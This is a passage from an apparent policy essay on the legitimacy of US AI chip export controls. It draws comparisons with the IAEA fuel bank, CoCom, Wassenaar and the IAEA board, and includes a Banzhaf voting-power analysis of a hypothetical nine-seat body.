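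Blake's theory gives the operator more support. In *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001), he argues that coercion always needs a justification that the person coerced could accept. A state's laws on property, contracts and tax determine what each citizen ends up with, so the poorest citizens can ask why the laws leave them with less. Blake accepts that states also coerce foreigners, but he thinks different kinds of coercion need different justifications.

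An end-use rule works like a small piece of property law, because it determines what owners may do with chips they already have. By Blake's reasoning, the Malaysian operator could ask why the related licence rules treat it worse than a neighbouring American-owned competitor with the same safeguards. This narrow claim to equality would require BIS to treat similar companies alike, much as the WTO judges required in the shrimp case. It wouldn't entitle Malaysia to as much compute as the United States has, and it would give nothing to countries with no chips for BIS to regulate.

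### Whether one country's gain is another's loss

The economist Fred Hirsch observed in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that if everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees better. Philosophers call a good positional when its value to one person depends on how much others have. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006) that inequality in such goods harms those who have less, even if their own amount stays the same.

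The value of inference compute mostly doesn't depend on how much others have. A model that finds a tumour in Kuala Lumpur is just as useful if hospitals in Boston have a hundred such models. Relative position matters more for frontier training compute, since armies and companies want better systems than their rivals have. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less advanced compute to partners. She expects a lead to reinforce itself, because whoever has the most compute can also run the most experiments. Under this policy, partners could get more compute every year and still fall further behind.

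The compute needed for a given level of ability is falling steadily, which reduces the disadvantage. At the rate Egan cites, a halving about every eight months, a country with an eighth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about two years. That delay is a real but temporary loss for a hospital, but it might decide the outcome for an air force or a company competing for the same customers.

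If frontier compute is positional, meaning that its value depends on how much others have, sharing it more evenly is one fair response, but it could speed up a dangerous race. A better one would be a common limit on frontier training that binds American developers as well as foreign ones. This would reduce the harm to countries behind the leader without giving them more chips. Limits that apply only abroad leave the leader's advantage in place.

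### Chips, rented compute and models

A country that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them or use models that others have trained. These kinds of access differ in what they allow and in how easily someone else can end them.

| Access | What the user can do | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Own chips | Train, adapt and run models | Nobody remotely, in most cases, but suppliers can refuse replacements and BIS can restrict uses |
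| Rented compute | Much the same, within the contract | The cloud company, or a government with power over it |
| A model on its developer's servers | Ask it questions and build products on it | The developer, or a government with power over it |
| A downloaded model | Run and adapt it on one's own or rented chips | Nobody can withdraw the copy, but the user still needs chips |

Renting compute is often better value than building data centres for ordinary needs. The World Bank notes that compute is easy to trade across borders and advises governments to weigh the cost of building data centres at home. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that rapid adoption of AI can matter more than self-sufficiency for countries behind the frontier. A sufficiency theorist could accept renting, provided the service is affordable and reliable.

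Access to rented compute may not be reliable. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87 per cent of the world's cloud computing exports, so a country that rents compute instead of buying it may still depend on Washington. Egan recommends giving partners useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier compute of their own, which would deepen this dependence. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies now sell "sovereign" AI packages that promise more local control, but Stanford HAI finds that these often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it.

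Full independence in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe almost $600 billion over ten years, according to an estimate cited by GZERO Media. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries use several suppliers and technical standards that make it easy to switch. President Emmanuel Macron has invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool their compute. Either approach would reduce the power of any one supplier, though using several suppliers offers less protection if they all use American chips.

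Access to models can therefore replace access to chips for most everyday purposes, but not for a government that wants to audit training on its own territory, train its own evaluators with confidential data, or keep pace with a rival. Such a government needs compute that no foreign official can easily cut off, so a promise of access will help it only if the promise is hard to break.

### Fair shares and the right to rule

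Even if the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divided the world's chips exactly as the best theory of justice required, it would still need a right to decide what their owners did with them. Finland distributes income more equally than the United States does, but that does not entitle the Finnish government to tax Americans, even if it would spend the money more fairly. Malaysians could likewise be pleased with their share of chips and still deny that BIS had any authority to set it.

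An unfair distribution also doesn't show that the authority overseeing it is illegitimate. Wealth is unfairly distributed in many countries, and their citizens still have reason to obey traffic laws and pay taxes. If foreigners had freely accepted BIS's authority through a body in which they had a voice, an unfair allocation of chips would give them grounds to demand a better one, but usually not to ignore every rule.

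An unfair distribution can still count against a ruler if it is bad enough to fail Buchanan and Keohane's tests of minimal moral acceptability or comparative benefit. But most of the world's compute gap existed before BIS restricted chip exports to most countries, and the Malaysian operator would still need a licence from Washington if the gap closed.

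## The nuclear fuel bank: can guaranteed access repair the deficit?

A recipient state with no say over chip rules might accept them more readily if it had a supply of compute that nobody could cut off. The closest precedent comes from nuclear policy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2010 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also approved a reserve of uranium for countries that lose their normal supply, which opened in Kazakhstan in 2019.

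### What the bank holds

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. Countries that can't enrich uranium buy this fuel abroad, and a supplier might stop selling to them over a political quarrel. A country could protect itself by building its own enrichment plant, but the plant could also make material for a bomb. The fuel bank is another way to protect countries against losing their supply.

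The bank is a store of uranium at a metals plant in the city of Oskemen. The IAEA, which owns the stock, says it holds 90 tonnes in a chemical form that factories can turn into reactor fuel, enough to power a large city for three years. The newspaper *Kazakhstanskaya Pravda* (2026) describes this as one full load for a standard 1,000-megawatt reactor. The bank could therefore meet the needs of a country with one or two reactors, but not those of a large nuclear industry.

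The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, started the project in 2006. It pledged $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments added $100 million. The Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026) lists $49.5 million from the United States, about $32 million from the European Union, $10 million each from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kuwait, $5 million from Norway and $400,000 from Kazakhstan. *The Diplomat* (2019) reports that the donors expected the money to cover 20 years of operation.

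To draw on the bank, a country must have lost the fuel supply to one of its power stations and be unable to buy uranium on the market or from another government. It must also have full-scope safeguards in force and be complying with them. The IAEA's director general decides whether the country meets these conditions, according to the agency's fact sheet. The country then pays the full cost of refilling the bank.

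The host plant reported that no country had asked for any uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. In January 2026 all 60 cylinders were still in storage. The IAEA intended the bank for rare use and the commercial market has kept working, so the lack of requests isn't necessarily a failure. But supporters also hoped the bank would persuade countries not to build enrichment plants, and there is little evidence that it has. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium, but it did so in a 2009 agreement with the United States, ten years before the bank opened.

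### Why developing states distrusted it

In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed guaranteeing fuel to countries that would "renounce" enrichment. Horner and Meier report in *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA* that many of the intended recipients complained and that US officials later dropped the condition. They add that by late 2009 every proposal for guaranteed fuel had come from a current or potential supplier.

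The G-77 (2009), a bloc of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, told a June board meeting that it rejected any plan that would discourage countries from developing their own fuel industries. It also doubted that the guarantee would work. Reactors need finished fuel assemblies, whose designs usually belong to the reactor's manufacturer, so a country without a fuel factory couldn't use the bank's uranium at short notice. A supplier that had cut a country off could claim a technical or commercial reason, then try to block the release inside the agency. The bloc also objected to excluding countries whose inspection records were before the board, since inspectors had sometimes written such reports in response to mere allegations. It wanted all the agency's members to decide by consensus.

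Malaysia was one of eight countries that voted in November 2009 against a similar reserve in Siberia, which Russia had offered to host. The board approved it with 23 votes in favour, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves Russian fuel bank proposal* (2009). A year later the board approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The table of votes in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* shows that none of the eight earlier opponents voted for it. Four abstained, and three, including Malaysia, had left the board. Pakistan stayed away, which Solar Daily describes as a deliberate gesture.

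The distrust was reasonable, because the first version required countries to give up enrichment and the later ones still aimed to make it less attractive. But persuading a country that it doesn't need an enrichment plant is different from forbidding one. A country that buys fuel because buying is cheaper and now safer has lost nothing it wanted. However, the suppliers also controlled access to enrichment technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its limits on selling that technology in 2011, so some countries could keep the right to enrich but find nobody willing to sell them the equipment.

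### What makes the guarantee credible

A supplier that quarrels with a customer can't take back the bank's uranium, because the IAEA owns it. The bank's location weakens this protection a little. It is in landlocked Kazakhstan, and the IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia and China to move uranium in and out. Either neighbour could obstruct shipments, though a country in need could try the other route.

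The director general also has to apply criteria known in advance. NTI argues that this makes the promise believable, but concedes that a government the agency criticizes, such as Iran's, may not regard the director general as neutral. The criteria partly address the G-77's worry about false excuses, because they depend on whether a country's supply has stopped and whether it can find another, and the country doesn't have to prove a political motive.

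Finally, countries that use the bank may still develop their own fuel industries. After the complaints of 2009, the IAEA wrote into the plan that access "shall not require giving up the right" to do so.

An American offer to Iran in 2026 had none of these features. The US envoy Steve Witkoff said Washington had offered to pay for Iran's reactor fuel if Iran stopped enriching uranium for ten years, and that Iran had refused, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt — Witkoff*. The United States would have controlled the payments, and soon afterwards the two countries were at war. Iran may have refused because it wanted to remain able to build a bomb quickly, but even a government without that aim would hesitate to rely on an enemy for its fuel.

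### Who could withdraw the AI benefits

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access.

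*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the best-known proposal for a bargain over AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own AI developers for safety, share the benefits of AI with other members, and keep advanced chips and cloud computing from countries that stayed outside and might undercut the agreement. Recipients would help write the terms from the start. They could choose among cheap access to models, help in adapting them, reserved computing power for running them, training and cash. A member that broke the safety rules could be expelled and lose access to both chips and models. The value of the promised access would therefore depend on who judged whether a member had broken the rules. O'Keefe expects powerful members such as the United States to keep using intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy to correct the others.

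O'Keefe also points out that a country might accept chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), leave the agreement and use them to build something dangerous. He therefore wants benefits that a country can't keep if it defects, while a recipient worried about American pressure wants benefits that nobody can take away. The fuel bank mostly avoids this problem. The IAEA can hand over low-enriched uranium permanently because it is useless in a bomb without further enrichment, whereas a chip that runs a hospital's model can be misused as it is.

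If an international body distributed the benefits, at least no single supplier would control them. Belfield's proposed agency would share the benefits of AI as well as certify countries' regulation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to underserved countries. It might offer membership as a reward for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A country that left the agreement could then lose access, as under O'Keefe's plan, but a joint institution would make the decision.

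*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits. Delivered chips are harder to take back than access to a model, as the previous section explained, and a share of profits lasts only as long as the payer is willing or legally bound to pay.

A UN capacity fund would depend on donors' willingness to keep paying. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a panel advising the UN secretary-general recommended a global fund, with voluntary contributions from governments and companies, to help countries without enough computing power, data or expertise. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends money from development banks, published eligibility criteria with independent review, and software that users can move between providers. Published criteria would protect applicants from favouritism,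 and movable software would make a cut-off less damaging. But donors could still let the fund run out, and the fund would still need American permission for restricted chips.

The US government's own scheme is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. It helps groups of US companies sell packages of chips, models and applications abroad, with support such as government loans. The buyer gets a commercial contract, and every package must comply with US export controls, so the Commerce Department can later restrict a sale it promoted.

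Egan advises giving partners AI applications so that they want less frontier compute of their own, which resembles the hope that the fuel bank would discourage enrichment. But the IAEA promised that recipients could go on developing their own capacity, whereas Egan's 2025 report for CNAS, a research institute in Washington, recommends conditions on data centres in the Gulf to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States.

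### Why chips make a poor stockpile

A government that distrusts these promises might prefer a warehouse of chips under international ownership. Uranium is suited to this arrangement because it stays useful in storage. Technicians tested the bank's 60 cylinders in 2023 and 2024 to check the steel for leaks, and the uranium inside was still as useful as before. AI hardware loses value much faster. Gomes cites an estimate that its cost falls by about 30 per cent a year.

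Suppose an international body buys $100 million of chips and stores them. If the price of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year, buying the same amount in new chips after *t* years will cost $100 million × 0.7^*t*. Meanwhile, Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The last column below uses a factor of 2 and assumes that the chips were initially just enough for one frontier training run.

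| Years in storage | Uranium still usable | Cost of the same computing power, bought new | Share of a leading training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 tonnes | $100 million | 100% |
| 1 | 90 tonnes | $70 million | 35% |
| 2 | 90 tonnes | $49 million | 12% |
| 5 | 90 tonnes | $17 million | 0.5% |
| 7 | 90 tonnes | $8 million | 0.06% |

After seven years, about the fuel bank's present age, the body would own computing power worth $8 million. To keep the reserve worth $100 million, it would have to buy about $30 million of new chips every year, or $600 million over 20 years. The fuel bank's donors hoped $150 million would cover the same period.

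The loss matters less for running finished models than for training new ones. An old chip still performs as many operations as it did when new, so a hospital could run the same model on it for years if software still supported the chip. But the body would still have done better to buy the chips later, when they were cheaper, or to rent them out in the meantime.

### Guaranteeing working capacity

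Renting out the reserve might solve much of the problem. An international body could own data centres in several countries and sell computing power at market prices, on condition that ordinary customers give up their capacity when a member state loses its supply. The rent would help pay for new chips. If the body ran 50,000 chips and promised each of 20 members 5,000 in an emergency, it could help ten members at once.

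An insurer can promise more than it holds because its customers' houses rarely all burn down together. But one export decision in Washington can cover dozens of countries. If the United States cut off all 20 members, each would get only half of what the body had promised. The body would need more chips or smaller promises, perhaps limited to hospitals, public services and safety testing.

The reserve would also have to act much faster than the IAEA. A reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, which leaves time to apply to the director general. A hospital that uses a model on a foreign server can't wait that long. The reserve would need to take over automatically and be reviewed afterwards. It would also need its own models, because spare chips are of little use to a hospital that has lost its model. The G-77 made a similar point about uranium and finished fuel.

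The United States would have to promise not to use its export rules against the reserve. A British-led scheme, the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, offers a model. Under its draft agreement, set out by the IAEA, the supplier's government promises not to interrupt enrichment services as long as the buyer complies with the supplier's international obligations and published licensing standards. A version for compute should fix those standards at the date of signing, at least for a minimum supply. Otherwise BIS could publish a stricter standard and end the supply without breaking the promise.

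Engineers may eventually be able to build part of the promise into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes processors that would let a country use a shared model in private. The sender could not take the model back but would keep control of how it was deployed. That would solve much of O'Keefe's problem. But similar hardware could also let groups of states disable one another's chips by withholding an operating licence, so a recipient would need a way to check which kind it had received.

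### Whether benefits can give a right to rule

O'Keefe expects benefit-sharing both "to legitimize" his agreement and to compensate countries for its burdens. Compensation is easier to defend. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may forbid someone a risky activity, even if he would probably have harmed nobody, provided they compensate him for the disadvantage. One of his examples is forbidding a man with epilepsy to drive. By the same reasoning, if a limit on computing power protects everyone from a dangerous model, the companies that lose business have a claim to compensation. Nozick's argument doesn't cover limits that protect an American lead, since a Malaysian company that threatens only that lead isn't exposing anyone to danger.

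The compensation also has to reach the people who bear the losses. A ministry in Kuala Lumpur might receive free computing power while a local data-centre operator loses its Chinese tenants. The government could tax other parts of the economy to help the operator, but a supplier state can't assume that it will.

Shared benefits can give people a further reason to comply. H. L. A. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that those who benefit when others restrain themselves under common rules owe the same restraint in return. A country that is safer because its neighbours don't train dangerous models would be taking advantage of them if it trained one itself. Nozick objected that giving people something pleasant isn't enough to put them in debt. In his example, neighbours set up a public-address system and take turns to entertain one another. A man who has enjoyed the broadcasts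 from his window doesn't owe them a day's work if he never agreed to take part. A government that applies for guaranteed compute has sought the benefit knowing its terms, so Hart's argument might well apply to it. But his argument requires restraint on all sides, so it fits O'Keefe's plan, which would regulate American developers too, much better than it fits the present chip rules.

Critics of benefit-sharing worry that it gains acceptance without giving anyone a say. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, stress that countries develop and govern AI under existing inequalities, and that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who receives its benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends benefit-sharing to the US government as a strategic way to secure international agreements that would help every state that signed. A bargain that helps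 both sides is unobjectionable, but it doesn't give the provider a right to govern, just as a factory owner who builds good houses for his workers doesn't gain a right to run the town, even if most of them are glad to have the houses.

A benefit that the supplier can withdraw may even increase the supplier's power. Once a country's hospitals and tax offices rely on subsidised compute, the supplier can also threaten to withdraw it. The critics are right about such benefits, which include most of what the export packages and voluntary funds would provide.

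A guarantee that the supplier can't revoke has the opposite effect, because it makes refusing easier. If Malaysia's public services could keep running whatever Washington did, its parliament would have less to fear from rejecting laws that support the American controls, so a vote in favour would be better evidence of consent. The guarantee would help the data-centre operator less, because the operator would still need its licence.

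The fuel bank's recipients had some part in setting its terms. Suppliers dropped their demand that recipients renounce enrichment after developing countries complained, and the suppliers needed approval from a board on which several of those countries had votes. BIS needs no such approval for its chip rules.

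## CoCom, Wassenaar and after: would seats repair the deficit?

Seats in a body that makes chip rules would let recipient states vote on those rules, as some developing countries could vote on the fuel bank. Governments have run export-control bodies with voting members since 1950. The value of a seat in them has depended on how many votes a decision requires and on whether exports go ahead when members disagree.

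### CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its Western European allies agreed to coordinate their limits on trade with the Soviet bloc. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, met in an annexe of the American embassy in Paris. It had no founding treaty and kept its discussions secret. By the end its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

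CoCom kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods, including computers. If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to Moscow, the French government asked the committee for an exception, which any member could refuse. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States stopped approving exceptions for the Soviet Union, and for most of the 1980s its veto alone kept the embargo in place for every member. Adding goods to the lists also required unanimity, so even a small member could block a new control, though it still needed every other member's consent to exempt its own companies from an existing one.

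The veto did not make the members equal. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to delay a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, which the European governments supported. It bypassed CoCom and ordered foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and European firms that used American technology under licence, not to supply the equipment. The order resembled the later foreign direct product rule. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts, and Washington withdrew its order within five months. The Europeans won because they were able and willing to defy the order, and their seats in CoCom had little to do with it.

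CoCom shared some power among the suppliers but none with the outsiders who had to follow its rules. Neutral countries such as Sweden, Austria and Switzerland had no seat. In the 1980s the United States offered them easier access to American technology if they adopted similar controls, much as BIS now rewards governments that tighten theirs.

### Wassenaar

CoCom's members closed it in March 1994. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and they wanted Russia to join CoCom's successor. In July 1996, 33 governments, including Russia's, started the Wassenaar Arrangement. Membership later grew to 42. It includes four of the five main chip suppliers (all but Taiwan) and several countries that buy most of their advanced technology abroad, such as India, Mexico and South Africa. China is not a member. Wassenaar publishes its control lists, so manufacturers in non-member countries such as Malaysia can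 at least read them. Under its founding document, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

Wassenaar's members agree on the lists by consensus, but each government decides its own licences, and none can stop another's sale. A veto in CoCom kept the embargo in place when members disagreed about a sale, which suited the strictest member, whereas a veto in Wassenaar can keep a new technology off the lists, which suits the most permissive.

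Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used Wassenaar's consensus rule to block most new controls. To get around this, Spain, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and other members put similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology into their own laws in 2023 and 2024. BIS did the same in September 2024, and let companies ship many of the newly controlled goods without a licence to countries with matching controls.

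This looser system has no votes. Governments take part by copying the list, so no single country can block it. But India, Mexico and South Africa, which had a veto at Wassenaar, have none over lists that a few richer members settle among themselves. The suppliers wanted to avoid Russian obstruction, but they also excluded recipient states that had not caused the problem from the decision.

### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the chip controls

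Washington needed Dutch and Japanese help with its first chip controls. In October 2022, BIS stopped American toolmakers from equipping China's most advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could have taken over some of the lost business. The three governments reached an unpublished agreement in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands followed in September with licences for the more advanced models of ASML's older type of lithography machine. Both governments presented the controls as their own security policy.

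This was better evidence of consent than a purchase order, since the two governments bargained for months and had something Washington wanted. But they knew that the United States could control many of their machines without them, because the machines contain American parts. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some ASML machines that the Dutch had left uncontrolled, when those machines were going to advanced Chinese factories. A year later the Dutch government adopted the requirement as its own and took over the licensing.

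BIS also treats the suppliers unequally. When it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. A committee that gave each supplier one vote would obscure this inequality, and the smaller suppliers might often vote as Washington wished.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains, is the closest thing today to a club of chip-producing states. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), the members in June also included Argentina, Costa Rica, the European Union,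 Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the UAE. Taiwan has endorsed the declaration and takes part without signing it.

Many of these members are recipients. Even Poland, which the Diffusion Rule ranked below Germany, has an indirect place, because the European Commission signed for the whole EU. But Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that the declaration does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would.

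On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints it in full. The declaration calls the protection of sensitive technologies "a shared endeavor", supports cooperation in enforcing the members' "respective policies", and sets out plans for five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. It contains no voting rule and no way for one member to challenge another's export controls.

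The next day the US Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule. The rule named Singapore, which had just signed, as one of five countries with a high risk of diversion. Israel is a founding member, but its chip designers cannot become authorised under the rule. Membership may have made it easier for Singapore's minister to reach the head of BIS within two days, but a call after the decision gives a country much less say than a vote on it. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, three of the other countries that BIS singled out, have not signed.

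Pax Silica mostly promotes trade and investment, so it would be slightly unfair to judge it as an export-control body. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, said in June that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". But the United States was restricting several of its partners in the group, and the group gave them no joint procedure for discussing the restrictions.

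### The US–China dialogue

China has gained a different kind of voice, through direct talks with the United States. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely, though only the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

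Paul Triolo, a technology analyst interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the US and Chinese governments would each have to make their own companies report serious incidents before the incident channel could work. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. An AI agent that broke into websites in the other country might qualify.

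Only the United States and China have seats in the dialogue. Its published terms do not mention chip licences, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the chip dispute was still unresolved when the presidents met again on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed there that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Other countries therefore cannot read its terms or hold anyone to them.

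Beijing says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That would give Malaysia a voice. But if a global regime grew out of an agreement between Washington and Beijing, as Barnett expects, Malaysia would probably see the terms only after the two had settled them. The five permanent members of the Security Council negotiated Resolution 1540 in much the same way.

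### The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA's Board of Governors is the best existing example of a body that gives seats to both suppliers and recipients. Article VI of the agency's Statute sets out two ways of filling the board's 35 seats.

The outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of source materials such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the board adds the most advanced member from that region. In practice, it designates 13 members in total. Their terms last one year, but the board can designate them again, so the leading nuclear states are almost always on the board.

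The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 to two-year terms. Five seats go to Latin America, four each to Western Europe and Africa, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, and one each to South East Asia and the Pacific and to the Far East. The last two seats rotate among groups of regions. A country elected to one of the regional seats cannot stand for such a seat again in the next term, so countries like Malaysia serve only intermittently.

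Each governor has one vote. The board needs two-thirds of those voting to set the budget and a simple majority for most other matters. If all 35 vote, the 13 designated members need the votes of at least five elected members to pass anything. Some designated members are themselves developing countries, since the most advanced state in every region gets a designated seat.

An AI agency could copy the IAEA and reserve board seats for the most advanced countries, but someone would have to judge which countries those were, and the judgement may not be purely technical. In 1977 the IAEA's board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt, although South Africa, then under apartheid, had the continent's leading nuclear industry. That decision was defensible, but an outgoing board could use the same discretion to keep out a rival.

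A more serious limit is that the board doesn't decide who may buy a reactor. It approves inspection agreements and can report a country to the Security Council, but suppliers set their conditions of sale in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where most recipients have no seat. If an AI agency followed the nuclear pattern exactly, Malaysia would help decide how inspectors examined its data centres, but BIS would still decide whether Malaysia got any chips.

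### Proposals for joint approval

Several writers want some AI decisions to require the agreement of more than one government. As Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Belfield's plan for an international agency also includes an American-led partnership to develop frontier AI. The partnership would keep the United States in charge of the most advanced work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), proposing that only a single institution, backed by its member states, be allowed to develop advanced AI.

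Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to meet regularly and revise the compute limit, and regulators to be able to change it quickly, because better training methods would soon make any fixed limit too high. A country that had voted for the original limit would then be bound by one that the panel had chosen. Seats on the panel, or a vote on its members, might matter more than a vote on the treaty.

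Engineers might eventually build joint approval into the chips. One design that Ansari reviews puts thousands of tiny security blocks inside a processor. Each block holds an allowance of computation that runs down with use, and the chip stops unless a valid licence renews the allowance. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. If a licence needed digital signatures from, say, seven of nine governments, no state could approve a large training run alone, even on chips it already had.

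Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough chips had it. He finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. But he thinks hardware that reveals tampering would be good enough, as with nuclear inspections, so chips would not have to be tamper-proof.

If governments could not agree, a rule requiring joint approval of large training runs would also stop the training, while a rule requiring joint approval of chip controls would allow the exports to proceed. The training rule would bind American developers and could give recipient states some power over the countries that lead in AI, but the chip rule would limit only what suppliers do to others.

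### Votes in a nine-seat body

Suppose a new body decides on chip restrictions, and five supplier states and four recipient states each have one vote. The suppliers always vote together, so in effect there are five voters: a bloc with five votes and four recipients with one each.

The Banzhaf index measures how much power a voting rule gives each voter. The American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised it in 1965 by showing that three members of a county board in New York State had votes that could never change a result. A voter is decisive when a proposal passes with its vote and fails without it. To calculate the index, one counts how often each voter is decisive across all the ways the others could vote, then divides by the total for all voters.

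For each voter, the other four can vote yes or no in 16 combinations. If five votes are enough, the bloc wins alone, so it is decisive in all 16 cases and the recipients are decisive in none.

If a proposal needs six votes, the bloc must win over at least one recipient. At least one recipient is in favour in 15 of the 16 combinations of recipients' votes, so the bloc is decisive in those 15. A recipient is decisive only when the bloc votes yes and the other three recipients vote no, which is one case. There are 15 + (4 × 1) = 19 decisive cases in total, so each recipient has 1/19 of the power.

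At seven votes, the bloc needs at least two recipients to vote with it. There are 6 ways for exactly two to agree, 4 for three and 1 for all four, so the bloc is decisive in 11 cases. A recipient is decisive when the bloc and exactly one of the other three recipients vote yes, which can happen in 3 ways. The total is 11 + (4 × 3) = 23, so each recipient has 3/23 of the total.

At a threshold of eight votes, the bloc needs three recipients and is decisive in 4 + 1 = 5 cases. A recipient is decisive when exactly two of the other three agree, which again can happen in 3 ways. The total is 5 + (4 × 3) = 17, so each recipient has 3/17 of the decisive cases.

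The last two columns of the table show how often a restriction that the suppliers support would fail. The first of these assumes that each recipient is equally likely to vote yes or no, and the second that each has an 80 per cent chance of voting yes.

| Votes needed | Power of the supplier bloc | Power of each recipient | Deadlock at 50% support | Deadlock at 80% support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
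| 6 | 15/19 (79%) | 1/19 (5%) | 6% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 11/23 (48%) | 3/23 (13%) | 31% | 3% |
| 8 | 5/17 (29%) | 3/17 (18%) | 69% | 18% |
| 9 | 1/5 (20%) | 1/5 (20%) | 94% | 59% |

Giving recipients seats under simple majority rule would therefore do nothing to repair the deficit as long as the suppliers voted together. A threshold of seven votes looks like the best compromise. Raising it to eight increases each recipient's share of voting power, but only because the supplier bloc loses power. Each recipient's vote is still decisive in only 3 of 16 cases, and deadlock becomes far more likely.

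When five votes are needed, the recipients' weakness also depends on the suppliers voting together. If the Netherlands voted independently, the other four suppliers would need one more vote, which could come from the Dutch or any recipient. Each recipient would then be decisive in 2 of 32 cases, or one-sixteenth, the same share as when all five suppliers vote together and six votes are needed. Malaysia therefore has an interest in how freely the Dutch government can disagree with Washington.

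The index doesn't account for who writes the proposals, and it is calculated as if each government voted independently and at random. In practice, recipients who share a grievance would vote no together, so deadlock would be more common than the table shows for the same average level of support.

### Pressure on seat-holders

Even a vote that could decide the result gives a state little influence if the state risks too much by voting as it wishes. In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. India voted with the majority. Days earlier the American ambassador in Delhi had warned that Congress would probably reject the planned nuclear deal with India if India didn't vote against Iran. India may have agreed with the resolution anyway, but it had much to lose by opposing it.

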